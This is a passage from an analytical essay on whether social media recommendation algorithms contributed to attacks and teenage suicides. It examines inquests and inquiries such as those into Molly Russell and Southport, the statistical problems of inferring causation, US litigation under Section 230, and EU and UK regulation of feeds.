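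Critics then blamed YouTube's algorithm, although his heavy use of YouTube is not evidence of how he found the videos. Vice quotes the commission as having "no doubt" that he subscribed to right-wing channels. He may have looked for those channels, or YouTube may have recommended them before he subscribed. Chen and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in their browsing study. He also did almost all of his viewing before YouTube began demoting borderline videos in January 2019, so later studies that found few rabbit holes can't settle how he found the videos. The Hill reported that YouTube replied that it remained committed to removing violent extremism and hate speech, which concerns moderation more than recommendations.

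The attacker's own account may also be unreliable, because he might have wanted to hide his contacts on the forums, and anonymous posts are hard to trace. Rogers (2026), in *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?*, says that two authors with very limited resources have since discovered far more than the commission disclosed. Rogers is mainly concerned with the intelligence agencies, but the official account of the attacker's online life may be incomplete too.

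### Buffalo and forums without personalised feeds

In May 2022, a gunman murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. The state attorney general's office reviewed thousands of pages of documents and social media content, as well as several platforms' policies (Amsterdam News, 2022). The office concluded that racist and violent material on "4chan, Reddit, and elsewhere" had radicalised him (Axios, *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say*, 2022), and it particularly blamed fringe sites such as 4chan.

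4chan's boards show everyone the same threads instead of predicting what each visitor will engage with. The most recently answered threads normally come first, so busy ones stay near the top. Reddit does rank posts, partly by users' votes, so some of what the attacker read was ranked. Even so, the attorney general's findings suggest that someone can absorb a violent ideology largely without a personalised algorithm, from a site with little moderation and many users who share that ideology.

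A different ranking system on Facebook or YouTube would not have changed what he read on 4chan. It could have mattered earlier, if a recommendation first led him towards such sites. Victims' families have also sued companies with ranked feeds. Experts who spoke to Michigan Public (2022) thought that efforts to prevent such attacks should not focus mainly on online spaces.

### The Southport attacker's search on X

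The first report of the Southport Inquiry (2026) examined the murders that preceded the British riots of 2024. Minutes before he left home, the 17-year-old attacker searched X for a video of a bishop being stabbed in Australia three months earlier. The inquiry concluded that he probably watched it. He could search for it because he had given X a false date of birth, which X did not check.

Police also found pictures and articles about wars, torture and genocide on his devices, along with cartoons of killings and rape. He had twice downloaded an academic paper that contained an al-Qaeda training manual, but the police found no sign that he supported any ideological cause. The inquiry could not identify the source of all this material. He had erased his browsing history shortly before the attack and deactivated one of his X accounts that day. X told the inquiry which accounts he followed from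 his remaining account, but gave it no data on his posts or likes. Data on his posts and likes would still not have shown what X had recommended to him.

The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, had "no hesitation" in concluding that violent and misogynistic material had "fed" the attacker's "already unhealthy fascination with violence". This finding concerns the material's effect on him, regardless of how he came across it. Most of the specific evidence shows him searching for such material deliberately, from at least November 2019, when he was 13 and looked up school shootings on a school computer. Nobody knows what he had already seen at home by then.

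Fulford was more confident about some other causes. He found that the attack would not have happened if the attacker's parents had reported what they knew in the week before it, because the police would have arrested their son. He said only that stronger age checks on X "might" have affected the attacker's search, since the attacker often used software that disguises a user's location. The attacker had bought machetes and made a crude preparation of ricin long before he watched the video, so it cannot explain those acts, although it may have strengthened his resolve that morning.

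The second phase of the Southport inquiry began hearings on 8 September 2026 (Barlow, 2026, *Families hope second phase of Southport inquiry will bring change*). The inquiry has requested statements from companies including X, Meta, Google and TikTok, according to Sky News (2026). In November, X's head of compliance and safety told the inquiry that the violent video watched by the Southport killer did not break X's rules and that British adults could still watch it behind a warning (Brahde, 2026, *Violent video watched by Southport killer still on X*). The second report is due in spring 2027, according to Local Government Lawyer.

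### The death of Molly Russell

Molly Russell, from Harrow in north-west London, died in November 2017 at the age of 14. According to evidence at her inquest in September 2022, she had liked, saved or shared 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, of which 2,100 (13%, or 11 to 12 a day) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide (Malay Mail, 2023).

These figures come from her own reactions, so they do not show what share of her feed was about such subjects. Instagram could not supply everything she had viewed or searched for, according to Newsio (2022), and it no longer held anything from before those six months. Her family noticed her becoming quieter and more withdrawn over the year before she died, so the surviving records start too late to show whether the posts or this change came first.

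The evidence about recommendations was better. Police told the court that Instagram's algorithm had recommended 476 accounts to Molly Russell, 34 of which had sad or depressive content, according to Campaign Asia. That is only 7% of the accounts, but a single account can supply hundreds of posts, and the court had no figure for what a typical 14-year-old received. The Independent's *Molly Russell* reports that Pinterest, where users save images to themed boards, sent her emails with titles such as "10 depression pins you might like". Pinterest had probably inferred her interest from what she saved, since she had put 469 images on a board of mostly bleak material and 155 on a more positive one. But she had not asked for the emails, and her family kept receiving such messages after her death.

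The coroner in Molly Russell's case, Andrew Walker, found that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, "some of which were selected and provided without Molly requesting them". Leigh Day, the law firm that represented her family, quotes him in its statement *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022). He concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content, and that the material she viewed had probably "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

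A contribution can be more than minimal without being the main cause, and the coroner did not say that she would have lived without the posts. His finding covers everything harmful that she viewed, including anything she had looked for herself, and he did not separate the effect of the recommended posts from the rest. Coroners in England cannot decide who is legally liable, although the family said that platforms had been "formally held responsible" for a child's death.

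Witnesses at the Molly Russell inquest disagreed about how dangerous the posts were. Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, described them as "by and large, admissive", meaning that people were admitting to their feelings, according to ITV News' *Molly Russell inquest* (2022). She thought it was safe for people to express themselves this way but conceded that two of the posts had broken Instagram's rules. Navin Venugopal, a child psychiatrist and the court's independent expert, said the material would "certainly affect her and made her feel more hopeless". He said he had slept badly for weeks after looking at it, according to LBC's *Psychiatrist ‘did not sleep well’ after viewing content seen by Molly Russell* (2022). Pinterest's witness, Judson Hoffman, accepted that his site had not been safe when Molly used it.

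Lagone and Venugopal disagreed partly about whom the posts had to be safe for. Lagone was defending a rule for everyone aged 13 or over, while Venugopal was assessing the effect on one depressed girl. Venugopal's evidence is more relevant to her death, and he had no commercial interest in the answer. But he knew that she had died when he studied the posts, and he could not observe what would have happened to her without them.

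Walker (2022) urged a review of the algorithms that Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter used to provide content. He did so in *Molly Russell*, a report on preventing future deaths, which he sent to the four companies and the British government.

### Other inquests

In October 2026, Johanna Thompson, a coroner in Norfolk, said that Adriana Retyte, who was also 14, had viewed suicide-related videos and images on TikTok in the week before she died, and that they could have influenced her decision. This finding is weaker than the one about Molly Russell. EconoTimes' *Molly Rose Foundation Urges TikTok Algorithm Inquiry After Girl's Death* (2026) reports that the foundation then asked the regulator, Ofcom, to investigate TikTok's recommendations. TikTok's algorithm chooses most of what its users see, so it may well have recommended the videos, but Adriana could also have searched for them.

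On the day she died, 15-year-old Frankie Thomas used a school iPad to visit websites about self-harm and read stories about suicide on Wattpad, a story-sharing site. Leigh Day's *Teenager Frankie Thomas took her own life after reading graphic content online* (2021) reports that the coroner at her inquest found that her school's failure to block such sites had contributed more than minimally to her death. The coroner applied almost the same legal test as in Molly Russell's case, but to missing web filters.

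The cases differ widely in how well they support the claim that a platform recommended the material:

| Case | How the person came across the material | Evidence of recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Molly Russell | Her own activity, recommended accounts and unrequested emails | Strong for some of it |
| Adriana Retyte | Videos and images on TikTok | Plausible, but she may have searched |
| Christchurch attacker | YouTube channels he subscribed to, and forums | Possible, but unproven |
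| Jools Sweeney | Unknown, with private messages as another possible factor | None yet |
| Southport attacker | A search on X, school searches, downloads and unknown sources | Weak |
| Buffalo attacker | Mainly 4chan, with some Reddit | Weak |
| Frankie Thomas | Websites and stories she opened on a school device | Weak |

### Starting from the people who were harmed

All these investigations began after someone had died. Investigators found disturbing material and asked whether it had contributed to the deaths. They did not examine people who had seen the same material and never hurt themselves or anyone else, so they could not tell how much seeing it raised the risk of such harm.

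Statistics drawn only from deaths have the same flaw. New Statesman cites research in which suicide-related internet use appeared in 24% of suicides among people aged 10 to 19, or 43 deaths a year. Imagine a million teenagers, 25 of whom die by suicide in a year, and suppose that six of the 25 had seen many posts about suicide. Whether that is alarming depends on how many of the million had seen as many:

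| Teenagers who saw many such posts | Deaths per million among them | Deaths per million among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 25 | 25 |
| 60,000 | 100 | 20 |

In the first row, the posts make no difference to the death rate. In the second, teenagers who saw the posts died at five times the rate of those who did not. Coroners would see the same six deaths in both cases. Even in the second row, 59,994 of the 60,000 survived the year, so the survival of nearly everyone who sees such posts is not evidence that the posts are harmless.

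The Oxford survey of English pupils can't provide a fair comparison for the research on deaths, because the two measured different things in different ways. The survey counted any self-harm content that pupils remembered seeing, while the research on deaths counted suicide-related internet use that someone reported after a death.

Investigators examine social media more closely in some cases than in others. Molly Russell's family and their lawyers spent years obtaining records, and Meta handed over more than 1,200 posts less than a month before the inquest. Jools Sweeney's first inquest barely considered social media. The best-known cases may therefore have unusually strong evidence about feeds, and other deaths in which a feed played a part may go unnoticed.

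### What a matched comparison would add

Researchers could run a case-control study, matching each teenager who died with several living ones of the same age and sex who had similar histories of depression and self-harm. They would compare what the platforms had shown each teenager over the same weeks, counting recommended posts separately from posts that came through searches, followed accounts or messages. This design suits rare outcomes because it starts with cases that have already occurred.

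A study comparing the feeds of teenagers who died with those of living teenagers would need far fewer people than an experiment. Suppose 10% of the living teenagers had feeds full of posts about suicide, and that such a feed doubled the odds of death. With four living teenagers for each one who had died, a simple version of the study would need about 150 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting the link. The research that New Statesman cites implies about 180 deaths a year in this age group.

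If teenagers who died by suicide had been recommended more posts about it than equally depressed teenagers who survived and had searched for such posts just as often, that would be much better evidence that the feed contributed than any single inquest could provide. It would still not be conclusive, because a recommender may respond to a worsening mood that no doctor has recorded, and the darker feed would then partly reflect a risk that already existed. Researchers could reduce this problem by checking whether the recommendations changed before the teenager's own searches and viewing habits did.

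Attacks are too rare and varied for the same method to work as well. The Southport attacker's school reported him three times to Prevent, Britain's counter-terrorism programme, so it would be better to compare him with other children reported by their schools than with teenagers in general. Most of those children never attack anyone, and some probably watch similar material.

British law still makes such studies difficult. Coroners can ask Ofcom to obtain a dead child's social media data, but this power does not cover an attacker's accounts, and public inquiries cannot use it. The Southport Inquiry recommended that the government consider closing both gaps. A matched study would also need the records of living people, with their consent or in anonymous form, and platforms would have to save the records from the relevant weeks before they were routinely deleted.

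## How courts and regulators decide whether a feed caused harm

Courts have to decide whether a feed caused one person's injury even when nobody knows everything the feed showed. In the United States, families who blame recommended posts for a murder or a suicide have mostly lost, often before any court examined the evidence. Juries found against Meta and YouTube in 2026, but more over addictive design and unfair business practices than over harmful posts. European and British regulators have an easier task, because they only need to show that a feed creates a risk.

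### What a claimant has to prove

In a civil case, a claimant usually has to prove both general causation, that this kind of feed can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation, that the feed caused the claimant's own harm. The standard of proof is "more likely than not", a probability above 50%.

Courts use different tests for causation. Under the but-for test, the harm must not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If a company removed a safeguard and a teenager with a long history of depression then died, the family would have to show that the teenager would probably have lived with the safeguard in place. California uses the substantial-factor test, which requires the conduct to have contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. This test resembles the coroner's test in Molly Russell's case and suits injuries with several causes, but California courts normally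 still reject a claim if the same harm would have happened anyway.

A court can also accept that conduct contributed to an injury but reject the claim because the connection was too remote. Lawyers call this limit proximate cause, and it usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Suppose a feed drove a man to despair and he crashed his car into a shop. The shop's owner might pass the but-for test but still lose on proximate cause.

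### From relative risk to probability

When courts cannot tell what would have happened to one person, some turn to statistics about groups. They start with the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among similar unexposed people. The share of exposed cases attributable to the exposure is then:

share attributable = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

Suppose 130 in every million people with a certain feed are injured each year, compared with 100 in a million without it. The relative risk (RR) is 1.3, and 30 of the 130 injuries, or 23%, are attributable to the feed. With an RR of 2 the share is 50%, so the feed is more likely than not to have caused a randomly chosen injury only if the RR is above 2. In 1995 a US appeals court applied this reasoning to Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, and required families to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk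 of birth defects. Other courts treat a doubled risk as useful evidence but do not require it.

A strict threshold can leave real injuries uncompensated. In the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges, the estimated number of students with depression rose from 25 to 27 in every 100, a relative risk (RR) of 1.08. If all 27 sued, the chance that Facebook had caused any one student's depression would be only 7%. A court that required a probability above 50% would reject all 27 claims, including the two that were justified. With an RR of 2.1, all the claimants would win, although nearly half would have become depressed anyway.

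The formula can also understate how often an exposure causes harm:

- An average can hide a vulnerable group. If a feed quadruples the risk for a tenth of users and does nothing to the rest, and everyone starts with the same risk, the overall RR is 1.3. But the share attributable is 75% in the vulnerable group.
- Some people may benefit. If the feed caused 40 injuries per million and prevented 10, the total would still rise from 100 to 130, but the feed would have caused 31% of the injuries instead of 23%.
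- The formula counts only extra cases. If a feed brought forward a death that would otherwise have happened later in the same year, the yearly total would not change.

It can overstate causation too, if the exposed people were already at higher risk.

Researchers have no agreed relative risk for feeds. To calculate one, they would first have to agree on whether exposure means using the app, seeing harmful posts or having a ranked feed, and then count injuries among similar people with different feeds. Most experiments have measured small changes in mood or attitudes, and the hate-crime studies compared whole places rather than individuals. Costello and colleagues tell judges that features such as autoplay and engagement-based ranking reliably increase the time people spend online, but that evidence on longer-term mental health effects is still developing. Judges and juries therefore have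 to rely more on expert witnesses, internal documents and the claimant's own history.

### Whose conduct is a recommendation?

In the United States, a case can also end before anyone considers causation. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A family therefore cannot sue YouTube simply for hosting a racist video. Courts disagree about whether recommending the video is YouTube's own conduct.

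In the Buffalo families' case, *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a New York appeals court, the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reviewed the main rulings. The ruling most favourable to claimants was *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), about a girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous challenge on her For You page. A federal appeals court held that TikTok's algorithm was expressive activity, so the recommendation was TikTok's own speech and Section 230 did not protect it. That ruling let the family's case continue but did not decide whether the recommendation had caused her death.

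Another federal appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The claimant, whose father was one of nine Black people murdered by a white supremacist at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. The court compared the algorithm to newspaper editors choosing what to put on the front page, and held that Section 230 barred the claim. The US Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

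In the Buffalo case, the Appellate Division, Fourth Department sided with Meta. The majority reasoned that if every recommendation were the company's own speech, platforms would be liable for every defamatory post their algorithms displayed, which Congress had meant to prevent. It added that the First Amendment would protect any recommendation that did count as the company's own speech. The judges called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition for the companies.

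The second half of that argument is less secure. The Supreme Court has said that choosing and arranging other people's posts is protected expression, but it did not consider feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no independent content standards. Costello and colleagues think courts could therefore treat engagement-based ranking as product design. If courts agree, a company that demotes violent posts could have more constitutional protection than one that ranks purely by engagement, because demotion reflects a judgement about content.

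Claimants have had more success when they blame a feature the company made itself. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the claimants sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Section 230 did not apply because the alleged danger came from Snap's filter rather than from users' posts.

The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, proposed a middle position in its brief to New York's highest court, according to its page on *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Companies would not be liable for recommending posts unless they contributed to the alleged illegality in some way beyond amplification, but they could be liable for design or engineering decisions that cause harm. Under that rule, a claimant could sue over notifications that wake children at night but probably not over a feed full of self-harm posts.

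In 2025, before the public knew about TikTok's holdback experiment, a court also dismissed *Nasca v. ByteDance*, a suit Chase Nasca's family brought against TikTok's parent company. A claim about the experiment would concern the company's own decision more directly than a claim about the videos would. But under the but-for test, the family would still have to show that the missing safeguard would probably have saved him.

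### The Buffalo families' final state appeal

The Buffalo families argued that their claims were about addictive design, which Section 230 might not cover. They pointed to features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications through the night. The dissenting judges on the first appeal accepted this argument and quoted the gunman, who had called himself "a literal addict" to his phone.

The majority thought the argument failed to explain the murders. It said nobody could plausibly allege that the killer would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. This is a serious problem for lawsuits over violence. Claimants can plausibly explain the attack by blaming racist posts, but then they face a Section 230 defense. They may avoid that defense by blaming endless scrolling instead, but they would struggle to explain why the user became a murderer.

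On 23 November 2026, New York's highest court dismissed the claims by four votes to three. According to *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026), the majority found that the complaints failed to show that the attack was "a natural and foreseeable consequence" of how Meta, Google and Reddit had designed their platforms. The court was deciding whether the lawsuits could go ahead, so it assumed that the families' factual allegations were true. Its ruling therefore concerns the limits of legal responsibility and is not evidence of how the feeds affected the gunman.

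The court upheld the dismissal of claims against 4chan, Discord, Amazon and Twitch under Section 230, because the complaints had not specified what was addictive about those services. The state attorney general had particularly blamed 4chan for radicalising the gunman, so the company with perhaps the strongest evidence against it did not need to argue about causation.

In *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman describes the vote as closer to 3-1-3, with Judge Caitlin Halligan deciding the outcome. Halligan agreed with the dissenters that the families had adequately alleged addictive design. But she joined the majority because the platforms had allegedly harmed the gunman, who then planned and carried out an attack on other people. She knew of no case in which a court had held that provocative content proximately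 caused a violent crime. She also warned that companies could be liable for an enormous range of acts if a correlation between social media use and a harmful act were enough to establish liability.

Halligan had "little doubt" that a claimant could connect harm to young users' own mental health with a platform's design. A footnote in the majority opinion limits the ruling to cases where the platform allegedly harmed the attacker rather than the claimants, so a teenager who sues over their own self-harm could still succeed in New York. According to Peltz, a lawyer for one of the Buffalo families said they were considering their options.

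### What juries decided in 2026

In March 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman in Los Angeles, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). Hers was the first claim by an individual to reach a verdict in the current wave of American lawsuits. Under California's test, the jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. Because of Section 230, the judge told them not to consider the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

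The jury therefore found that the design of the platforms harmed one person. The verdict leaves open whether harmful posts contributed, or whether a different ranking system would have helped her. A design that keeps someone scrolling also exposes them to more posts, including harmful ones, but the jury did not have to decide how much that mattered.

In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict against Meta and Google (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta then appealed, challenging the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube appealed a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

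The second Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict. Two teenagers said that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll had made them use the platforms compulsively, and that this had led to depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled before the trial, and Meta settled with the second teenager two days after jury selection began. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Claims Journal reports that the previous two test cases had also ended in settlements or withdrawals, and that the first school district chosen for trial had settled with all the companies.

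Thousands of lawsuits are pending, and one verdict shows almost nothing about how many of those claimants a platform harmed. Settlements are also weak evidence, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial whether or not it caused an injury. This applies to Meta's August settlement with most American states, in which it agreed to pay and to add child-safety measures. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) put the number of states at 47, and later reports raised the value from $17 billion to as much as $18 billion.

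### New Mexico

In its child-safety case, New Mexico sued Meta over how the company designed and ran its products and deliberately avoided suing it as a publisher, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that the jury concluded Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation.

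The penalty depended on the number of violations, so the jury did not have to trace any particular child's injury to a feed. The case also covered contact between children and predators, which may have little to do with ranking.

In August, a judge then ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with public health or safety. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for young people's treatment. Meta must also follow measures such as monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications for five years, according to The Jerusalem Post. Meta said it would appeal. Lubin (2026), who was an expert witness in the case, calls the ruling the first finding that a social media platform had caused a public nuisance, in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*.

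*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the judge compared the platforms to factories and psychological harm to their pollution. The comparison helps explain why the state's task differed from an individual's. A court can order a factory to clean up a river without knowing which residents its waste made ill. Similarly, the state could rely on evidence about children as a group, even if that evidence would be too weak to prove what caused one child's depression.

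A separate New Mexico case led to a $25 billion penalty against Meta in October, but it mainly concerned false statements about users' privacy. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that jurors rejected the state's argument that Facebook had made false claims about removing harmful content. Claims Journal reports that the verdict also covered how Facebook handled hate speech. Either way, the case was about what the company told users, so the size of the penalty doesn't show how much harm its feeds caused.

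### Regulators and risk

A regulator can act on effects too small to win an individual lawsuit. In the invented example with an RR of 1.3, no claimant could prove with statistics alone that the feed had probably caused their injury. But among ten million users, the feed would cause 300 extra injuries a year, and a regulator could reasonably require the company to reduce them.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to children and to users' mental health. In February 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. It criticised infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and said TikTok had not adequately assessed how they could harm users. It suggested that TikTok might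 have to change its recommender system and introduce effective screen-time breaks. TikTok rejected the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

These findings are closer to the Los Angeles verdict than to the claim that feeds amplify harmful content. The Commission is still investigating rabbit holes as a separate part of the same proceedings, which began in 2024. It could establish a breach by showing that feeds repeatedly narrowed to harmful themes and that TikTok had done too little about it, without linking a recommendation to a death. The unpublished results of TikTok's holdback experiment would be highly relevant.

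Britain regulates the content of children's feeds more directly. Under codes in effect since 25 July 2025, Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, tells platforms with risky recommender systems to keep posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds and to make violent and hateful posts less prominent. A company may use other methods if they meet the same legal duties, but Ofcom can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue if it fails to meet those duties.

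Little evidence so far suggests that these rules have reduced exposure. In the Molly Rose Foundation's surveys, about as many teenagers had recently seen high-risk material in spring 2026 as just before the rules took effect. But Ofcom's rule about recommendations might have worked even if that share did not change, because teenagers can also find such material through searches or messages. A better test would count the harmful posts that each platform recommended to accounts it knew belonged to children, before and after July 2025, and report figures for the most heavily exposed children as well as the average. It would also need to include children who, like the Southport attacker, had given a false date of birth, because filters for children's feeds don't apply to accounts registered as adults'.

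### Access to the companies' records

European researchers now have a legal route to some of the evidence that courts and regulators lack. Under the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, and the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Examples in the rules include data on individual users' exposure to content, the data used to personalise recommendations and the results of tests that compare versions of a product. With such records, researchers could measure what ranking added to vulnerable users' feeds without relying on volunteers' browser extensions.

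Researchers must apply through a national regulator and show that they can protect users' privacy. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. In October 2025, the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made even public data too difficult for researchers to access, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

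Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to give researchers a similar right to demand data. The European law also lets researchers demand data only to study risks in the EU, which limits its use for studying TikTok's holdback experiment, because the people in the holdback group were in the United States.
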